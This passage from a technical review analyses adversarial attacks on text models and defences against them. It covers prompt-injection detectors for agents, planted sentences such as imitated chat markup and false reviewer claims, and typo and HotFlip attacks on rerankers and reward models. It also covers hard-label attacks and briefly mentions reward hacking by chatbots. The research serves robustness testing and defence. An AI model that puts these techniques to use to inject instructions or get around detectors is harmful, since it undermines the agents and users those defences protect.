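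Without a detector, the agent completed 65.8% of the AgentDojo tasks, and attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time. On AgentDyn, the figures were 46.7% and 35.1%. The detector thus provided most of the protection even without adversarial training. Adversarial training reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 8% to zero but lowered task completion by another 16 percentage points. On AgentDyn, the agent could complete almost no tasks when attacked sentences were given just 5% of the weight.

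The smaller differences on AgentDyn are uncertain. Raising the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 makes it delete fewer sentences, which should help the agent complete more tasks, but the completion rate fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. The 10-point drop between α = 0 and α = 0.005 could therefore be largely chance.

The best setting also depends on the task. Adversarial training reduced performance only slightly in the banking and workplace-chat tasks but greatly in the GitHub tasks, where it also did less to stop attacks.

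### Differences from text classifiers

Embedding perturbations protected language models from real text attacks much better than they protected BERT from word substitution. One likely reason is that the task is simpler. A sentiment classifier has to give different answers to different attacked reviews, whereas a language model can give the same refusal to every harmful request, and most of these models could already refuse. The detector has a similar advantage because every attacked sentence has the label "malicious". Its vectors also represent whole sentences, so a small shift in one may be closer to a paraphrase than a shift in a single word's embedding is.

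The same asymmetry explains where performance drops. Biasing a sentiment classifier towards one label immediately lowers its clean accuracy. A language model that refuses too readily can keep its MMLU score, because the test contains few questions that look harmful and is often run in a mode where the model doesn't refuse.

Adversarial training sometimes improved classifiers' clean accuracy, especially when there was little data. The closest equivalent in large language models is that MMLU scores rose after consistency training for most of the Gemma models. None of the continuous adversarial training experiments showed a comparable gain in the quality of written answers.

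## How defences and their costs shape new attacks

The limits and costs of existing defences suggest an argument for designing new attacks:

1. Training a model against an attack lowers the success of that attack and of similar ones.
2. A broader or stronger defence costs accuracy or computing time.
3. Developers therefore defend their models narrowly or lightly.
4. Defended models therefore still make errors under attacks that the defence did not cover.
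5. An honest test of a defended model therefore needs attacks aimed at those errors.

Researchers dispute whether a better defence has to cost accuracy, and the other steps also need checking.

### How far protection carries over

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber and colleagues trained models against one kind of attack and tested them against others. They studied three kinds of text-scoring model. Retrievers search a large collection for passages relevant to a query, and rerankers sort the best matches more carefully. Reward models score a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot.

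Three of the attacks edited an irrelevant passage or the worse of two answers, and succeeded if the passage then ranked first or the worse answer outscored the better one. The edits were simple typos (including repeated words), token swaps guided by the model's gradient (HotFlip), or swaps suggested by a separate language model. Another attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or the better answer, and succeeded if the score rose.

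The table gives success rates in per cent. Combined training uses typos, HotFlip, inserted text and PGD. The last column shows ranking quality out of 100 for the reranker, and the percentage of correct choices between answers for the reward model.

| Model and training | Typos | HotFlip | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker, ordinary | 94.2 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 21.1 | 61.5 |
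| Reranker, typos | 75.6 | 95.2 | 90.7 | 23.0 | 62.1 |
| Reranker, HotFlip | 85.2 | 88.3 | 91.4 | 21.8 | 61.5 |
| Reranker, PGD | 91.1 | 97.6 | 94.9 | 20.1 | 62.2 |
| Reranker, inserted text | 96.2 | 100 | 95.9 | 0.2 | 61.9 |
| Reranker, combined | 80.8 | 94.5 | 92.4 | 0.3 | 62.4 |
| Reward model, ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.3 | 63.3 |
| Reward model, typos | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.8 | 63.0 |
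| Reward model, HotFlip | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.0 | 63.2 |
| Reward model, PGD | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 2.0 | 63.3 |
| Reward model, inserted text | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Reward model, combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

Training on typos or HotFlip helped against both, but it did not protect the reranker from inserted sentences. Training on inserted text almost eliminated that weakness but made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to edits. The same training gave the reward model some protection against edits too, so how far robustness carries over to other attacks depends partly on the model.

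Combined training protected against the widest range of attacks, but was not always the best defence against a single one. The reranker, for example, resisted typos better when trained on typos alone. Edit attacks still had high success rates because they could take up to 512 steps, and combined training mainly slowed them down. For typo attacks on the reward model, the average number of steps rose from 98 to 276, counting failed attacks as 512.

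Larger models were not reliably more robust. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on 26 million comparisons. Attacks using typos succeeded on 86% of texts for the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 84% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Attacks that inserted sentences succeeded most often on the largest model.

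### Planted sentences and disguised characters

Khan and Akhil P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, studied transfer between attacks on Laya, an open model that, like Jev, picks one of several options supplied with a text. Without access to the model's parameters, the attacker adds sentences to the text or changes how its characters are encoded. The attacker does not swap synonyms, so the results are only indirect evidence about word substitution.

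The researchers trained copies of Laya on one family of attacks each, or on four together, and tested them on families left out of training. They trained a control copy on the same number of extra texts, none of which contained attacks. The new planted sentences included commands in fresh wording, imitations of chat markup and false claims that a reviewer had confirmed an answer.

The first row gives the attacks' success rates against the control. The other rows show the change from the control in percentage points.

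| Attack used in training | New planted sentences | Disguised characters | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 34.3% | 34.7% | – |
| Commands to choose an option | −30.0 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| Bare labels, such as "Label: neutral" | −29.1 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Typos and other character noise | −4.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Harmless filler text | −15.8 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| All four | −30.0 | −3.0 | −1.9 |

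Training on either commands or bare labels protected the model from almost all the new sentences. All of these attacks add a sentence that names an option. Training on filler text, which contains no instruction, still cut the number of successful attacks by nearly half, perhaps because the model learned to give less weight to added text in general. Disguised characters remained a problem even for the copy trained on character noise.

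The changes in clean accuracy are too uncertain to show a loss. Khan and Akhil P trained each copy only once, and language models wrote the texts and their labels. The contrast between sentences and characters is much larger than the average difference of about one point that Khan and Akhil P found between two training runs of a similar model.

They also tested filters that clean a text before the model reads it. They wrote the first using only the four training families. It cut the success rate of command and label attacks by 72%, but cut the rate for new planted sentences by only 27%, from 36.8% to 27.0%. They wrote the second with the list of test attacks in mind, and it cut the rate for planted sentences to 15.5%. A defence can therefore look more general than it is when its designers know what the test will contain.

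### Attack budgets

A defended model may also fail against the attack used in its training if the attacker can search for longer. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a retriever trained heavily on typos. Their search keeps the most promising versions of a text at each step and edits each one in several ways.

| Search | Versions kept | Edits of each | Maximum steps | Success, ordinary retriever | Success, trained retriever |
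|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 8 | 8 | 128 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Larger | 16 | 16 | 512 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Training seems to stop seven in eight of the attacks that would otherwise succeed under the smaller search. It stops about one in five under the larger search, which can score 131,072 versions of a text, 16 times as many as the smaller.

A realistic query budget depends on the attacker's access to the model. Someone with a copy of the model can run a very long search, while someone attacking a service that limits queries may only manage a shorter one. Plotting success rate against the number of queries would show this difference, which a single success rate hides.

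Khan and Akhil P found a similar effect without any search for new wording. When the attacker used one held-out string, the copy of Laya trained on all four families gave the attacker's answer for an average of 5.3% of texts. When the attacker could try all 34 strings on each text, at least one worked on 57.9% of texts. If the strings succeeded independently, this figure would be at least 84%. It is lower because some texts are vulnerable to several strings and others to none.

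### Whether broader robustness has to cost anything

The experiments on scoring models are evidence against a fixed trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Tamber and colleagues compared ordinary training with six other kinds, including training on paraphrases, on each of the three models. At medium strength, average task performance rose in ten of the 18 comparisons, stayed the same in three and fell in five, never by more than 0.6 points. Four of the five falls were on the reward model, where combined training lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9%.

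Stronger training did not always reduce performance. Training on typos at the highest strength reduced the success rate of typo attacks on the reranker from 94.2% to 30.2%, while ranking quality rose slightly, from 61.5 to 61.8.

However, the researchers chose the medium strength because it gave the lowest loss on clean validation data. This favours settings that preserve ordinary performance, so the results don't show the effect of training for as much robustness as possible. Averages can also hide drops on individual datasets. At its highest strength, PGD raised the retriever's average score from 57.0 to 57.3 but lowered its score on a collection of real search questions from 51.6 to 42.5.

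Robustness can also bring benefits that accuracy tests don't measure. A chatbot trained to earn high scores from a reward model may learn to write answers that score well without being good. This is called reward hacking, and it works much like an attack that adapts to its target. A reward model with 8 billion parameters had almost the same accuracy after strong combined training (67.1%) as after ordinary training (66.9%). But in one comparison of chatbots trained with the two versions, a judge model rated the answers from the chatbot trained with the first version as better in 45.8% of cases and those from the other chatbot as better in 38.9%, with ties in the rest.

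These results show that the drawbacks of a defence depend on the task, the type of defence and its strength. They don't disprove the drawbacks found elsewhere, such as the accuracy lost to certified training.

Added computing time is a more consistent drawback, because most of these defences have to create and process extra texts. Combined training of the reranker took about 40 hours on four high-end processors, even though Tamber and colleagues used single-step attacks and gave each passage only one randomly chosen kind of edit or insertion.

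The claim that costs lead developers to defend their models narrowly has the least support, because none of these experiments examined how developers choose a defence. Tamber and colleagues point to another cause: researchers on search, reward models and chatbots have mostly worked separately, each group with its own attacks. If so, some defences are narrow out of habit, and developers could broaden them without losing accuracy.

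### Attacks designed for particular gaps

Several recent attacks need only the predicted label, so they still work when a defence hides or distorts the model's confidence. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) searches for a small set of words that keep the prediction from changing, then replaces them. Different attacks succeed on different texts, so *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) runs three existing attacks one after another.

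A third design, TDOA, targets models whose set of output labels varies, such as a chatbot that answers "happy" when the permitted labels include "joy" but not "happy". In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) group such answers into broader categories and prepare the attack on a substitute model.

| Gap | Attack | What the attacker uses | Defended models in the tests |
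|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is hidden or misleading | PivotAttack | Labels from up to 100 queries per text | None |
| One attack misses some texts | OASIS | Labels from up to 1,000 queries per text | None |
| Labels vary and queries are limited | TDOA | Labels of 50 sample texts, then one query per text | Models with paraphrased inputs or warnings in the prompt |
| Training covered only edits | Inserted sentences | No access to the model | Adversarially trained scoring models |

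Two attacks described earlier find weaknesses that other attacks miss. Antonym attacks find models that ignore real changes in meaning, and recalibration exposes models whose confidence is too extreme to guide a search.

PivotAttack usually did better than earlier hard-label attacks, often by small margins. Against Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that Liang and colleagues had fine-tuned for each task, it succeeded on 32.1% of MR reviews, compared with 30.0% for the next best attack. On long Yelp reviews, the figures were 3.9% and 3.7%. The model had received only ordinary fine-tuning, although they describe it as robust.

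The method's statistical guarantee is also weak. With the settings used, the chosen words have at least a 15% chance of being within 0.9 of the best choice on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard that almost any choice would meet. An experiment with randomly chosen words gives better evidence. The attack's success rate against a small recurrent network on MR fell from 50.6% to 46.0%, so the selection helps, but most of the success comes from other parts of the attack.

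The highest attack success rate in the main comparison, 93.5%, is weak evidence about robustness. It comes from an untuned Qwen2.5 on Yahoo! Answers, which chose the right topic for only 23.7% of unattacked questions, so the attack can have turned at most that share of answers from right to wrong.

OASIS succeeded on 42.0% of SST-2 sentences against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5. The best single hard-label attack, HQAAttack, reached 37.5%, and a manually chosen pair of attacks reached 41.6%. On the other three datasets, OASIS beat the best alternative by 0.7 to 2.9 points.

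One of its comparisons is inconsistent. A sequence of the three strongest single attacks starts with HQAAttack and tries the others only if HQAAttack fails, so it should succeed at least as often as HQAAttack alone. But on Yahoo! Answers, Chen and colleagues report success rates of 49.5% for the sequence and 55.8% for HQAAttack. The two figures may come from different test conditions, which would make OASIS's small advantages hard to interpret.

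The TDOA attack changed the answers of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 50.8% of texts in a five-level sentiment task with one query each, and on 80.7% with up to five attempts. Two defences that don't involve robust training lowered the success rate of a single attempt. It fell to 44.3% when another language model paraphrased each text first, and to 46.6% when the prompt included a warning.

Some of these changes may also have little to do with the attack. A review on the border between "positive" and "very positive" could change label after any rewording. Comparing the attack with randomly chosen synonyms, as Jin and colleagues did for TextFooler, would show how much the attack contributes.

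How well adversarial training or consistency regularisation would work against PivotAttack and OASIS is unknown, because neither paper tested models trained in those ways.

### When a success is not a model error

If an attack changes the correct label, a model that changes its answer has not made a mistake. This objection applies especially to attacks that target the words a prediction depends on, because those words often carry the meaning.

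In Liang and colleagues' example, "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", their method picks out "hard" and "resist". They write that changing these words destroys the positive sentiment. If so, a model that labels the changed sentence "negative" is correct. They asked ten students which words the method would choose and whether the choice seemed reasonable, but not whether the attacked texts kept their meaning.

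An attack can also improve the text it changes. In one example from Tamber and colleagues, the worse answer gave instructions for building a generator of racial slurs, and the better answer refused. After 195 word swaps, the worse answer outscored the refusal, but the swaps had also added a garbled statement that such content was illegal and not allowed, so part of the increase in score may have been justified. The researchers acknowledge that some swaps suggested by a language model may be valid rewrites for which a small change in score doesn't matter.

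In other cases, the label is probably still correct but the text no longer reads naturally. OASIS counted a film review beginning "coldly are now two signs" as a valid success. A reader could still tell what the critic thought of the film, so the model's error may be real. But the text is hardly a close rewording, and a grammar checker might catch it.

Invalid successes affect comparisons between attacks as well as estimates of robustness. If people accepted 80% of OASIS's successes on SST-2 as valid and 90% of HQAAttack's, both attacks would have a valid success rate of about 34%, and OASIS would lose its advantage.

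#### Checking the labels

The most direct way to check whether an attack's successes are valid is to have people label the texts, as Jin and colleagues did for TextFooler. This need not be expensive, because a small sample can be enough. If 85% of the successes are valid, a random sample of 200 would estimate that share to within about 5 percentage points.

Language models can do some of the checking, but they may make the same mistakes as the target model. When Lan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if two other models could recover the correct answer from the edited text, the share of texts with a successful attack fell from 69.7% to 36.6%. Many apparent errors remain, so the objection accounts for only part of the problem.

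Stricter automatic limits help less than they seem to. OASIS may change at most 10% of the words and must keep a sentence-similarity score of at least 0.9, yet the "coldly" example met both limits. Similarity scores are especially uninformative for long texts. Liang and colleagues report average scores between 99.3 and 99.5 out of 100 for six attacks on Yelp reviews, which average 133 words. In texts of that length, changing one decisive word may barely affect the score.

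Limits on attacks also involve a trade-off between success and similarity. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of broad categories in TDOA from two to four, average success on language models rose from 38.0% to 50.4%, but average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.976 to 0.947. To be compared fairly, attacks would need to have the same level of similarity or, preferably, the same share of labels confirmed by people.

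Another solution is to use changes that can't affect the correct answer. An invisible character doesn't change how a text looks to a reader, but one attack of this kind turned 72% of the correct answers from a fine-tuned version of Laya into wrong ones. Adding an unrelated sentence to a passage should not make it more relevant either. False claims that a reviewer has confirmed an answer are less clear-cut, since a person might reasonably treat them as evidence.

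### Trade-offs or better tests

The need for better tests is a stronger reason to develop attacks than the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because defended models still have weaknesses that testers need to find even where there is no trade-off. The reranker with the strongest typo training was slightly better at its task than the ordinary one, but inserted sentences still raised its scores in 23.4% of cases.

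A better test doesn't always need a new attack. Tamber and colleagues exposed large weaknesses with typos and random sentences, and Khan and Akhil P used fixed, handwritten strings. Both teams learned more by testing a wider range of attacks and allowing more attempts than they could have from one slightly more efficient search. Publishing new attacks also carries a risk, and Tamber and colleagues note that others could misuse their code to promote malicious content in search results.

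New attacks are most useful when a defence interferes with existing ones. Khan and Akhil P cite earlier work in which researchers broke thirteen published defences that had passed their designers' own tests. Anyone designing a new attack for a defence has to know how the defence works and run the attack on the defended model.

Testers can still use a defence's trade-offs to decide what to test. If a model kept its clean accuracy because training used very small perturbations, testers should try larger ones. If the model became robust by refusing more requests, they should count refusals of harmless requests before searching for another jailbreak.
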